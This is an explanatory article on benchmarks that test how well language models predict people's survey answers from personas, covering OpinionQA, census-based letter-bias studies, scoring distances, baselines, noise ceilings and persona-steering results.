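# Benchmarks for predicting people's survey answers from personas with language models

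## What the benchmarks ask of a model, and how answers are scored

Benchmarks for predicting survey answers test how closely a language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude) can reproduce the answers people gave in real surveys. The tester gives the model a survey question, usually with a persona, which is a description of the person or group whose answer the model should predict. A persona may be as short as "a Democrat" or as long as several hundred of one person's earlier answers. The tester compares the model's answer with what that person or group actually answered.

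Interest in such tests comes from two directions. Some social scientists would like to use a simulated sample, a set of model answers produced under many personas, where they now pay human respondents; Lisa Argyle and colleagues made an early case for this with simulated American voters. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, have something more modest in mind: models that help researchers to pilot a questionnaire and to decide which groups need extra respondents. People who study the models themselves want to know whose opinions a chatbot gives when nobody has told it whom to imitate. That was the question behind OpinionQA, a widely used benchmark that Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*

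### A question, a persona and a target

OpinionQA, for example, includes a question that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had asked people about how much easy legal access to guns contributes to gun violence. Pew offered four answers, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and recorded refusals separately. Santurkar and colleagues gave a model the same question, with the four answers and refusal lettered A to E. They placed a persona before the question in one of three forms: an earlier survey question about party with "Democrat" already filled in, a one-line self-description, or an instruction to answer as a Democrat would. The model has to supply the next letter.

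No answer to a survey question is correct in itself, so the benchmark's designers have to choose a target. One option is a whole population's opinion distribution, meaning the share of all respondents who chose each answer. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses this target for every question in 20 datasets, with a persona that describes everyone who took part, such as American workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Its subgroup targets count only the respondents who share one trait, such as being aged 30 to 49. Other benchmarks instead test a digital twin, a model that receives one real person's earlier answers or interview and has to predict that person's other answers.

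A model can do well on one of these targets and badly on another. Suppose 60 percent of Democrats answer yes to a question and 40 percent answer no. A model that answers yes for every Democrat predicts 60 percent of individuals correctly but gets the group badly wrong, because it predicts that no one answers no. If the model instead answers yes at random 60 percent of the time, it reproduces the group's split but matches only 52 percent of individuals. A simulated sample that matches the group therefore doesn't prove that any single simulated respondent resembles a real one.

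### Where the human answers come from

Three surveys supply much of the human data. One is the American Trends Panel, which Pew has run since 2014 and which has about 10,000 adult members. Nobody can volunteer to join. According to Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel*, Pew mails invitations to a random sample of home addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. Members then answer surveys, or "waves", on changing topics. Many waves go to only part of the panel, perhaps 5,000 people.

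The "true" distribution of answers that a model has to match depends a little on how people take the survey. NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey since 1972 and changes its question wording as little as possible, so that researchers can compare answers across decades. But in 2024 people took the survey in person, on the web or by phone, and the survey's *What's New in 2024* cautions that shifts since 2021 may reflect the new methods as well as new opinions. In *GSS 2024 AmeriSpeak Oversample*, Wells, Sparkman and Bautista (2026) compared extra respondents who answered only on the web with the main sample. They found differences on social issues and on confidence in institutions, among other topics, and thought the web format was a likely cause.

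Benchmark designers use the World Values Survey to compare countries. Its teams have worked in over 120 countries since 1981, and the eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page. The seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, covered adults living in private households, whatever their citizenship, mostly through face-to-face interviews. The organizers asked most national teams for an effective sample of 1,200 people, but accepted 1,000 in countries with under two million people and required at least 1,500 in large, diverse countries such as China or Brazil.

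Raw counts from any of these surveys would misrepresent the public. The European Social Survey (2023) gives a simple reason. If a pollster draws addresses at random and interviews one adult at each, a person who lives alone is twice as likely to end up in the sample as a person in a two-adult household, and three times as likely as one in a household of three. A weight corrects for this by making some respondents count for more than others. An older World Values Survey instruction, preserved in the catalogue of IHSN, the International Household Survey Network, applies the same idea to education: where a sample holds 10 percent too many university graduates, each graduate counts as 0.90 of a person. The human share for an answer is then

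share of answer *a* = (total weight of the people who chose *a*) ÷ (total weight of everyone who answered).

Pew uses a longer procedure that starts with each panel member's chance of selection, adjusts the weights until the sample matches known population figures, and trims the most extreme weights. This can correct the shares of graduates or young men in the sample, but it cannot guarantee that the young men who answer think like those who don't. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 percent for a February 2026 wave, after accounting for people who refused to join the panel or later left it.

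Weighting also reduces precision. That wave had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. An equally weighted random sample of the same size would have a margin of about 1.4 points. The loss can be much larger in subgroups. Wells and colleagues calculate that, on a typical question, the 592 Black respondents in the main 2024 General Social Survey sample provide about as much information as a simple random sample of 179 people. The 185 Asian, Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander respondents provide about as much as a simple random sample of 69.

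Survey results from small groups are noisy targets for a model to predict. Wave 82 of the American Trends Panel, which is included in OpinionQA, had 2,596 respondents. Suh and colleagues report that 0.7 percent of them were Muslim, or about 18 people. If 30 percent of all Muslim Americans hold some view, a random sample of 18 could easily show anywhere from 10 to 50 percent. For the roughly 1,700 White respondents in the same wave, the corresponding range is about 28 to 32 percent. For this reason, Hu and colleagues took subgroup targets only from five large surveys. They also left out combinations of traits, such as women aged 30 to 49, because each added trait shrinks the group.

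### Getting a distribution out of a model

A pollster collects one answer from each person and adds up the answers to get a distribution. A tester can get a distribution from a model in more than one way.

At each step in producing text, a language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). In a token-probability reading, the tester looks up the probabilities of the answer letters, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the letters' probabilities to add up to one. Software usually reports probabilities as logarithms, so the tester has to exponentiate them before rescaling. Santurkar and colleagues read models' answers to OpinionQA this way, leaving the "Refused" letter out of the main calculation and comparing refusals separately.

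Repeated sampling is closer to polling. The tester asks the model the same question many times, with some randomness in its output, and counts the answer letters. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) compress this into a single reply by asking the model for a string of 30 letters, as if 30 members of the group had answered in turn. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) describes the same method with digits instead of letters.

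To get a verbalised distribution, the tester asks the model what percentage of the group would choose each answer. The model might write that 25 percent would choose A and 20 percent B, and the tester uses those figures as the prediction.

These methods measure different things. Token probabilities determine how likely the model is to give each answer when it responds as a Democrat, whereas a verbalised distribution is the model's estimate of how Democrats answer. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) calls the first "behavior" and the second "knowledge". When three models predicted the opinions of particular countries, the two methods gave different most likely answers on 37 percent of World Values Survey questions. A score therefore depends on the method as well as the model, and benchmarks sometimes use different methods for different models. Hu and colleagues, for example, use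 token probabilities for base models, which have had only their initial training on text, and verbalised distributions for models with instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests and give answers that human raters prefer.

### Three distances and one worked example

The tester then uses a single number to measure how far the model's distribution of answers is from the human one. For the gun question, Santurkar and colleagues print the log-probabilities that text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model of the time, gave the four answers when prompted as a Democrat: −0.6, −0.8, −13.4 and −14.8. Exponentiated and rescaled, these become about 55, 45, 0 and 0 percent. The human shares below, 35, 30, 20 and 15 percent, are invented, so the example shows how the scoring works, not how well the model did. Two crude predictors are included for comparison.

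| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all | Wasserstein (steps) | Total variation | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (invented) | 35% | 30% | 20% | 15% | – | – | – |
| Model | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% | 0.70 | 0.35 | 4.01 |
| Equal shares | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Everything on the top answer | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.15 | 0.65 | infinite |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares:

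TV = ½ Σ |P(*a*) − Q(*a*)|,

where P holds the human shares and Q the model's. The model's differences are 20, 15, 20 and 15 points, which sum to 70, and half of that is 0.35. The figure has a plain meaning: 35 percent of the model's probability sits on the wrong answers. Halving avoids counting each misplaced point twice, once where it is and once where it should be.

Wasserstein distance also counts how far the misplaced probability has to travel. The model has 20 points too many on "a great deal" and 15 too many on "a fair amount". "Not too much" lacks 20 points and "not at all" lacks 15. The cheapest repair moves each surplus two steps along the scale, and 0.35 times two steps is 0.70. The shortcut, for answers in a fixed order, is to compare running totals:

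W = Σ |F<sub>P</sub>(*i*) − F<sub>Q</sub>(*i*)|,

where F(*i*) is the share of answers up to and including the *i*-th. The human totals run 35, 65, 85, 100 and the model's 55, 100, 100, 100. The gaps are 20, 35, 15 and 0, again 0.70.

Santurkar and colleagues prefer Wasserstein distance because most poll answers lie on a scale. If everyone in a group said "a great deal", a model that put all its probability on "a fair amount" would be nearly right, and one that put it all on "not at all" would be as wrong as possible. Total variation distance is 1 for both models, while Wasserstein distance is one step for the first and three for the second. The drawback is that it assumes all steps are equally long, so moving from "a great deal" to "a fair amount" counts the same as moving from "not too much" to "not at all". Total variation distance is the natural measure for answers without an order, such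 as a list of religions or of moral choices, because there are no steps between them to measure.

Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, works with ratios:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(*a*) × ln(P(*a*) / Q(*a*)).

KL divergence is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. Swapping the two distributions changes the result, which is why statisticians avoid calling it a "distance". In the form given here, it grows very large when the model gives almost no probability to an answer that many people chose. In the example, two such answers account for all of the 4.01, and the result would be infinite if the tester had rounded those probabilities to zero. Suh and colleagues train models with KL because it pushes them to give some probability to every answer people choose, then grade the trained models by Wasserstein distance.

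On all three measures, the model scores worse than a blind guess that gives each answer an equal share and ignores guns, Democrats and the question. Yet it ranked the four answers correctly from most to least popular, so a test that checked only whether its top answer matched the human one would give it full marks. The model gave too small a share to the two least popular answers, which 35 percent of people chose, and distribution measures penalize that heavily.

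### Floors and ceilings

A distance of 0.35 means little without a trivial predictor's score for comparison, and rescaling can hide the problem. Santurkar and colleagues, for instance, divide the Wasserstein distance by its largest possible value and subtract the result from one. On that scale, the overconfident model above would score 0.77, which looks respectable but is lower than the 0.88 that a prediction of equal shares for every answer would score.

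The baseline is the score of a trivial predictor, usually one that assigns an equal share of respondents to each answer option. Meister and colleagues report that this predictor's total variation distance averages 0.363 across three datasets, so a model at 0.30 would be only about a sixth of the way from the baseline to a perfect match. Hu and colleagues build the baseline into their score, which is zero for a model that does no better than equal shares.

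Predictions for subgroups need a stricter baseline, the national average. Suppose the invented shares above describe the whole country and Democrats split 45, 30, 15 and 10. Equal shares are then 0.25 away from the Democrats' answers in total variation distance, but the national shares are only 0.10 away. A model at 0.12 would easily beat equal shares, but its score would not show that it used the persona, because predicting the national shares for every group would do better.

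Floors also differ between groups, which can distort rankings. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their survey answers matched the verbalised distributions of OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, an open model, when the prompt contained no persona. Mongolia came second, level with Western countries, although the model's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues attribute this to Mongolian answers being spread almost evenly over the options, so that any flat prediction comes close. Mongolia's high rank is therefore little evidence that the model shares Mongolian views.

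The human ceiling, at the other end of the scale, is the best score one can reasonably expect given the noise in the human data. Suh and colleagues estimate it by drawing a new sample of the same size from the real respondents in a group, allowing repeats, then recomputing the weighted shares and measuring their distance from the originals. They do this 1,000 times and average the distances. On the OpinionQA questions, the ceiling is a Wasserstein distance of 0.031, compared with 0.178 for equal shares. Because smaller distances are better, they call the ceiling a "lower bound" and the floor an "upper bound", though the second term is loose because several of the models they prompted did worse than equal shares. A model that scored 0.10 would have closed about half of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

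The ceiling varies widely around the average. It is 0.012 for White respondents and 0.089 for Muslims, so a model at a distance of 0.10 would have a great deal of room to improve on the first group but almost no measurable room on the second. A model whose distance from the Muslim respondents was well below 0.089 across many questions would be suspect. Perfect knowledge of what Muslim Americans think would not help it reproduce the chance variation in one small sample, but having the survey's published results in its training data would, a problem researchers call contamination. Resampling also accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for errors from question wording, the interview method or the people who never answered.

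The method used to obtain a model's answer distribution can also limit how accurate it appears. When Meister and colleagues drew 30 answers at random from the true human distributions, the samples had an average total variation distance of 0.115 from those distributions. A model that writes 30 answer letters should therefore have about that much error even if it samples them from the true distribution.

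A digital twin's accuracy is limited by how consistently the person answers, rather than by sampling noise in a group. Researchers measure this consistency by asking the same people the same questions again later and counting how often the answers agree. This retest rate is a useful benchmark, but a twin can exceed it. If someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question 90 percent of the time, their answers on two occasions will agree 82 percent of the time, but a predictor that always names the usual answer will be right 90 percent of the time.

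## OpinionQA: American opinion polls turned into a test

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls that Pew ran on its American Trends Panel between April 2017 and July 2021. Each poll had a theme, such as guns, trust in science or economic inequality, and between 2,524 and 10,221 people answered it. The polls supplied 1,498 multiple-choice questions. Most ask for an opinion, but some ask about the respondent's own life, for instance how often they worry about debt or how many of the guns in their home they keep loaded. A language model can match people's answers to these personal questions only by drawing on what its training text contains about how Americans live.

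### Preparing the questions

Panel members answer a Pew questionnaire in order, but a model receives each question by itself. Santurkar and colleagues therefore rewrote questions that referred back to an earlier one and turned every item in a list into a full question. They dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. Otherwise they changed as little as possible and kept the options in Pew's order.

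For each question, OpinionQA contains the weighted share of respondents who chose each answer, both for everyone who took the poll and for each of 60 demographic groups. The groups are based on 12 traits, including age, education, income, religion, party and marital status. Each group is defined by a single trait, so the dataset has results for Democrats and for widowed people but not for widowed Democrats.

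Wasserstein distance needs every answer to have a place on a scale, so OpinionQA numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. Pew often lists a middle answer such as "neither" last, and numbering the options in order would put it at the end of the scale. For example, one poll asked whether economic conditions were helping or hurting white people, with four options from "helping a lot" to "hurting a lot", followed by "neither helping nor hurting". OpinionQA numbers the first four options 1 to 4 and gives "neither" their average, 2.5. It leaves refusals out of the distance because they have no sensible place on the scale.

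OpenAI's software reported probabilities for only the 100 most likely next tokens, and software from AI21 Labs, another developer, for only the top 10. If an answer letter was missing from the list, Santurkar and colleagues gave it the highest probability it could still have had. They found that, on average, at least 30 percent of each model's probability fell on the answer letters. They considered this reasonable, but for some models the method may discard more than half of what the model would have written.

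### The alignment score

The score for a set of questions is

alignment = average over questions of [1 − W ÷ (N − 1)],

where W is the Wasserstein distance in steps and N is the number of options without refusal. On an ordered scale, N − 1 is the largest distance possible, so dividing by it puts questions with two options and questions with five on the same footing. By "alignment" they mean only agreement in opinion with some chosen set of people.

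The gun question has four options, so N − 1 is 3. The model in the worked example was 0.70 steps from the (invented) human answers, so it scores 1 − 0.70/3, the 0.77 given earlier. Equal shares score 0.88. The prediction that put everything on "a great deal" was 1.15 steps away and scores only 0.62, although that option is the most common human answer. All three scores are in the upper part of the range, where scores on this measure usually fall.

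Santurkar and colleagues use this score in three ways. Representativeness is the alignment between the answers a model gives without a persona and those of a population, either all respondents or one group. Steerability is the alignment with a group when the prompt contains that group's persona. Consistency measures whether the group a model matches best stays the same across topics.

### What nine early models scored

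The OpinionQA study tested six models from OpenAI and three from AI21 Labs, with between 350 million and 178 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). All are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

No model's answers were close to those of the American public. Each of the 60 groups had answers closer to the national distribution than any model did. For comparison, Santurkar and colleagues also computed the alignment between pairs of groups on topics that divide them. Most models agreed with the public about as much as Democrats agree with Republicans on climate change.

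The table shows how four of the OpenAI models scored without a persona. The first two are base models and the last two had instruction tuning.

| Group | ada | davinci | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 0.805 | 0.769 | 0.742 | 0.679 |
| Democrats | 0.804 | 0.781 | 0.762 | 0.718 |
| Less than high school | 0.835 | 0.801 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
| Postgraduates | 0.800 | 0.775 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
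| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.801 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.828 | 0.795 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 and over | 0.800 | 0.770 | 0.752 | 0.698 |

The base models best matched the opinions of people with little schooling and low incomes. OpenAI's models that were instruction-tuned with human feedback were closer to the opinions of liberal, educated and well-off people. Santurkar and colleagues point out that these groups resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI described in an earlier paper, who were mostly young and had college degrees. They add that OpenAI had not disclosed who rated the models it sold, so the resemblance proves little.

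The tuned models "shifted towards liberals" only relative to other groups. They resemble every group less closely than the base model does, but the drop is smallest for Democrats and graduates. The score for Democrats fell from 0.781 with davinci to 0.718 with text-davinci-003.

Text-davinci-003 also descends from a different base model than davinci, so comparing them doesn't show the same model before and after tuning. AI21's j1-grande and its instruction-tuned successor are a closer pair. Between them, the Republican score fell from 0.797 to 0.776, while the Democratic score hardly moved, from 0.792 to 0.795. The tilt is similar but much smaller, and Santurkar and colleagues observe that the tuned AI21 model still matches much the same groups as the base models. They were also unsure whether the original j1-grande had already received some instruction tuning.

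"Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?" lists several groups that all the models represent poorly, including people over 65, widowed people and Mormons. For age, this holds mainly for the base models. The gap in representativeness score between the youngest and oldest Americans is 0.028 for ada, a base model, but only 0.002 for text-davinci-003, which was tuned on human feedback.

#### Collapse onto the commonest answer

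Much of text-davinci-003's low score comes from overconfidence. On a typical question, it gave one option more than 99 percent of the probability, though the gun question was a milder case. It put approval of Joe Biden above 99 percent. Real groups are not that united, even on questions that split the country along party lines.

Santurkar and colleagues tested whether this single answer was the most common one in any group. They sharpened each group's human distribution so that nearly all of it fell on the group's most common answer. This amounts to raising each share to the thousandth power and rescaling, so a lead of 35 percent to 30 becomes 100 to 0. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates well. It had learned liberals' most common answers but left out the liberals who answer differently. Santurkar and colleagues call this result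 close to a caricature. They note that the model would have scored as highly representative of Democrats on a test that compared only the most common answers.

So the fall in scores after tuning reflects changes in both which answer the model prefers and how certain it is. The change in certainty alone would lower the score, as the 0.62 in the worked example shows.

#### Why the smallest model came first

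The smallest of the nine models, ada, has 350 million parameters and the highest scores in the table. It more likely scored well because it spread its answers almost evenly over the options than because it had learned more about American opinion. The refusal figures fit this explanation. People refused to answer 1.5 percent of the time, and text-davinci-003 put 2.0 percent of its probability on refusing. Ada put 17 percent on it, roughly what a model would give that option if it hardly distinguished between the letters. Shuffling the options also made little difference to ada, whose overall score was still 0.814. Models of this kind can favour an answer's letter or position over its content, which is a further reason to distrust small differences between their scores.

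#### Consistency across topics

To measure consistency, Santurkar and colleagues start with each trait and find the group that a model matches best on average across all topics. They then calculate the share of topics on which that group is also the best match. Scores ranged from 0.39 for text-ada-001 to 0.62 for ada. Both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were liberal on most topics but closest to conservatives on religion.

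The measure records only which group the model matches best, and the lead over the next group can be tiny. Among party groups, text-davinci-002 best matches people who don't call themselves Republican, Democrat or Independent, at 0.765 over the whole dataset. Independents follow at 0.764, so a very small change in the answers could put a different group first. Santurkar and colleagues also note that people, like models, hold mixed views, so a low score isn't necessarily a fault.

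### Steering with a persona

The steering test covered 22 of the groups, such as Southerners, Hindus and people with incomes above $100,000, and used 500 questions on which these groups often disagree. Each persona came in the three forms shown for the gun question: QA (a background question with the answer filled in), BIO (a self-description) and PORTRAY (an instruction to answer as a member of the group).

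For every question, Santurkar and colleagues kept whichever form brought the model closest to the group's real answers:

steerability = average over questions of the best alignment among QA, BIO and PORTRAY.

This rule is generous because someone predicting an unknown survey result cannot use that result to choose the prompt. The steered model also gets three attempts at each question, while the unsteered model gets one, so some improvement would appear even if the three prompts changed the answers at random.

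Even so, the gains were modest. All the models except ada moved somewhat closer to the groups they were asked to imitate, but in most cases every group gained by about the same amount and the ranking of the groups stayed the same. In a policy brief, Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a model that starts out closer to liberals than to conservatives. Steering moderately improves how well it represents each group, but it still represents liberals better. The gap between groups after steering was smallest for text-davinci-002, which scored 0.824 for liberals and 0.798 for conservatives.

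Another result in the same paper casts doubt on how much of the gain came from the personas. To check the effect of prompt wording, Santurkar and colleagues put a plain instruction before the 500 questions, which asked the model to read carefully and select one option but mentioned no group. Davinci's alignment with people aged 30 to 49 still rose from 0.793 to 0.841, and to 0.850 when the instruction included a sample of the question format. With personas, davinci's scores for the 22 groups lay between 0.81 and 0.88. A base model may answer more like a survey respondent when the prompt has more text indicating a survey. To separate this effect from real steering, one would have to prompt the model as a Democrat and check that its answers moved closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans.

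The same check changed the ranking of the four base models, with ada dropping from first to last in the version with the sample format. The broad result held, as OpenAI's tuned models still scored well below the base models.

### A probe, and its limits

Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe, "not … a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". A model that matched a population perfectly would also reproduce its prejudices. No model can agree by default with both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. A model that imitates any group on request could deepen polarisation by telling each user what their own side thinks.

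Santurkar and colleagues also list limits of the data. The questions are in English and the respondents live in the United States. People, including some on Pew's panel, sometimes give pollsters the answer that sounds respectable. The largest doubt, which they leave open, is whether a liberal tilt in multiple-choice answers would also appear in open conversation, which is how most people use chatbots.

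OpinionQA is now also limited by its age. A question about whether racist remarks have become more common since Donald Trump's election is tied to the time it was asked, and a current model that answers it as Americans would today may score worse as a result.

### From groups to individual respondents

Pew publishes each respondent's answers, so a model can also be given some of one person's answers and tested on how well it predicts the rest. Hwang, Majumder and Tandon (2023) turned OpinionQA into such a test in *Aligning Language Models to User Opinions*. They had noticed that pairs of people with identical demographics agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of around 0.5 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

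Hwang and colleagues drew 100 respondents for each of the 15 polls. They used 20 percent of each person's answers to build the persona and asked text-davinci-003 to predict the rest. Some prompts included only the three or eight of those answers closest in meaning to the new question. In the second column of results, a prediction counts as right if it falls on the correct side, for example "likely" or "unlikely", even if the strength is wrong.

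| Persona | Exact answer | Correct side |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 62% |
| Demographics and ideology | 47% | 65% |
| The 8 most relevant earlier answers | 52% | 68% |
| Demographics, ideology and up to 16 earlier answers | 51% | 69% |
| Demographics, ideology and the 8 most relevant answers | 54% | 70% |

A person's earlier answers predicted their other answers better than demographics did, and a few well-chosen answers worked as well as a long list. The benefit varied by subject. Adding eight earlier answers to the demographic description raised accuracy from 51 to 63 percent on guns but lowered it from 49 to 48 percent on automation. Sometimes an earlier answer misled the model. One Black Democrat had said that "supporter of rights for LGBT people" did not describe them well. Given that answer, the model wrongly predicted that they would also reject "supporter of the Black Lives Matter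 movement", though it had answered correctly from demographics alone.

In *Persona-DB*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2024) tried to make better use of the earlier answers by having GPT-3.5 condense each person's record into specific opinions and then into broader attitudes, such as a general concern for social justice. To fill gaps, they took a quarter of the 40 entries in the prompt from people with similar attitudes. On three OpinionQA topics, this did better than prompts built from the raw record or from a plain summary, most clearly on global affairs.

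Li, Peris and colleagues (2023), in *The steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas*, went further and did without a written persona. They used 18,339 respondents and 1,476 questions. Their technique, collaborative filtering, is the one that shops use to recommend products. They coded each answer as a number *r* between 0 and 1 and looked for a list of 16 numbers for every person, *u*, and another for every question, *q*, such that

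*r* ≈ *u*₁*q*₁ + *u*₂*q*₂ + … + *u*₁₆*q*₁₆.

People who answer alike have similar lists. A small trained network then converts a person's list into an artificial token that goes in front of the question, while the language model stays unchanged.

With this method, four small open models correctly predicted 60 to 62 percent of individual answers, compared with 27 to 39 percent with ordinary prompts. Li and colleagues also tried replacing each person's list with the average for a group. For GPT-J, the best of the four models, the average list for the person's race gave 53 percent, the average for their party 56 percent and their own list 62 percent. Race alone reveals little about most opinions, so most of the improvement over ordinary prompts must have come from training on the survey, which shows the system how people tend to answer each question. Knowing the individual added perhaps nine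 points.

Li and colleagues also hoped to replace demographic groups with groups of people who think alike. They sorted respondents into six clusters by their lists; two leaned Republican and four leaned Democratic. The clusters predicted individual answers better than party membership did, by 0.1 to 1.4 percentage points.

For people not seen in training, performance depended heavily on how many questions they had already answered. GPT-J reached 41 percent after one answer, 49 after five, 55 after 20 and 59 after 100. With only a handful of answers, using the average list for the person's race would probably have worked better.

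### Personas inferred from shopping and film reviews

Few pollsters have a hundred earlier answers from each person they want to simulate. In October 2026, Lee, Perelli and colleagues asked in *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* whether other traces of behaviour could replace those answers. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, anonymised film reviews, shopping histories or answers to unrelated surveys. The model wrote a persona from each record and guessed 11 demographic traits. To simulate a group, the researchers took the 30 personas most confidently assigned to it, asked the model for a verbalised distribution under each one and averaged the results.

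Two of the five test surveys were OpinionQA's polls on guns and gender. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real groups' answers, so lower is better.

| Persona | Guns (wave 26) | Gender (wave 29) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.189 | 0.171 |
| "You are from USA" | 0.173 | 0.139 |
| One trait, such as "You are Male" | 0.178 | 0.130 |
| Invented by the model for the group | 0.190 | 0.157 |
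| Inferred from film reviews | 0.197 | 0.176 |
| Inferred from shopping | 0.189 | 0.160 |
| Inferred from answers to the other poll | 0.195 | 0.151 |
| The same, sorted by true demographics | 0.172 | 0.141 |

The elaborate personas mostly did worse than a single trait, and those from film reviews did worse than no persona. On guns, naming the group's trait gave slightly worse predictions than a stricter baseline, which told the model only that it was American, whichever group it was meant to simulate. That result doesn't suggest that the model made good use of the persona.

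Wrong guesses about demographics explain part of the failure. If the model infers from a woman's shopping history that she is a man, her persona is grouped with the simulated men. Lee and colleagues could test this with the survey-based personas because they knew the respondents' true demographics. Sorting the personas by true demographics improved the prediction in all 12 combinations of source and target survey. Giving the model the true demographics when it wrote the personas helped less reliably, and the resulting descriptions tended to focus on those traits and neglect the person's interests and habits.

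Personas did beat the single trait when they came from the target survey itself. Lee and colleagues found this advantage on the General Social Survey once the model had each respondent's true demographics and at least 40 percent of the questions. With 80 percent of the questions, the distance fell from 0.131 to 0.111, from 0.147 to 0.139 and from 0.169 to 0.153 in three random splits. They ran most of their other comparisons only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance. They advise against replacing real respondents with personas from outside sources, especially for groups that pollsters find hard to reach.

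## The census test: do survey answers from models mean anything?

OpinionQA measures a model's opinions by the probabilities it gives to the answer letters (A, B, C and so on). This works only if the probabilities depend on the content of the answers, not just on their letters. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) tested this with questions from a United States census survey and found that the letters and the order of the answers explained most of the differences between base models.

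### Twenty-five factual questions

The questions came from the Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey for 2019 and cover facts such as sex, education, health insurance, marital status and income. About 3.2 million people supplied the human answers. Factual questions suit this test because the true share giving each answer varies widely from question to question. The population splits almost evenly between men and women, while most people answer no when asked whether they gave birth in the past 12 months.

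Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues put the questions to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters, one question at a time and without a persona. They used normalised entropy to measure how evenly each model spread its probability:

H = −Σ p(*a*) ln p(*a*) ÷ ln *k*,

where *k* is the number of answers. H is 1 for equal shares and 0 when one answer has all the probability. A 95 to 5 split on a yes-or-no question gives 0.29.

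The entropy of people's answers varied greatly from question to question, but the entropy of any one base model's answers hardly changed. A model that spread its answers evenly on the question about sex did much the same on the one about recent births. Larger models spread their answers more evenly on nearly every question. The models seemed to be responding to something that all the questions shared, most likely the lettered format.

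### Measuring and removing a preference for A

To test this, the researchers asked each question with its answers in different orders while the letters stayed in alphabetical order. They defined

A-bias = (average probability of choosing the letter A over all orders) − 1/*k*.

If a model's answers don't depend on the letters, its A-bias is zero, because each answer is labeled A equally often. The table shows two hypothetical models' answers to the question about recent births.

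| | Chooses A when A is "No" | Chooses A when A is "Yes" | A-bias | Average share for "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows only the letter | 70% | 70% | 0.20 | 50% |
| Also responds to the content | 90% | 30% | 0.10 | 80% |

With "No" listed first, the letter-following model gives it 70 percent, which seems to reflect the fact that most people did not give birth. With the order reversed, it gives "No" only 30 percent, so its average is 50 percent and favors neither answer. The other model gives "No" 90 percent in one order and 70 percent in the other, and its average of 80 percent reflects the content of the question.

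The same method works for longer lists. With *k* answers there are *k*! possible orders, and each answer stands beside each letter in exactly 1/*k* of them. If a model chooses letters by a fixed habit, every answer therefore receives the same average:

(P(A) + P(B) + …) ÷ *k* = 1/*k*.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call the averaged shares the adjusted response. They used every order of the choices for questions with up to six answers, and at most 5,000 orders for questions with more. For OpenAI's models, which they had to pay to use, they used at most 50 orders.

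Averaging can hide what a model has learned when its preference for a letter is very strong. Suppose a model would favour "No" by three to one without letters, but the letter A multiplies an answer's odds by 60. The odds of choosing A are then 180 to 1 when A is "No" and 20 to 1 when A is "Yes". The adjusted share for "No" is 52 percent, rather than the 75 percent it would be without letters. An even adjusted response can therefore result from a strong letter preference, even if the model favours one answer.

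All 43 models had a substantial A-bias. It was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, and instruction-tuned models had about as much of it as base models. Reversing the order of the answers to the question about sex could make GPT-2 appear to represent a population with far too many women or far too few.

In another experiment on base models, the researchers shuffled the letters too, so that the answer marked A might come last. Models preferred a particular letter more often than a particular position, and the letter preferences declined less with model size. When the researchers replaced B with I, small models came to prefer I. This fits the researchers' guess that models favour letters that are also words often used to start English sentences. Using letters with more similar frequencies, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias somewhat but increased the position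 bias, so changing the labels does not replace shuffling.

### Why flat answers look like agreement

After adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question, whatever their size, so they gave equal shares to men and women, for example, and to people who had and had not recently given birth. The instruction-tuned models' entropy varied more from question to question, but most of these models were no closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to equal shares on only 6 of the 25 questions.

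That last comparison is a harsh one, because a model can fail it and still predict the census much better than equal shares do. Suppose the census split is 90 to 10 and a model answers 65 to 35. The model fails because its total variation distance is 0.15 from equal shares and 0.25 from the census, but equal shares are 0.40 from the census. GPT-4's 6 out of 25 therefore shows that its answers were too flat, but not that they contained no information about the population.

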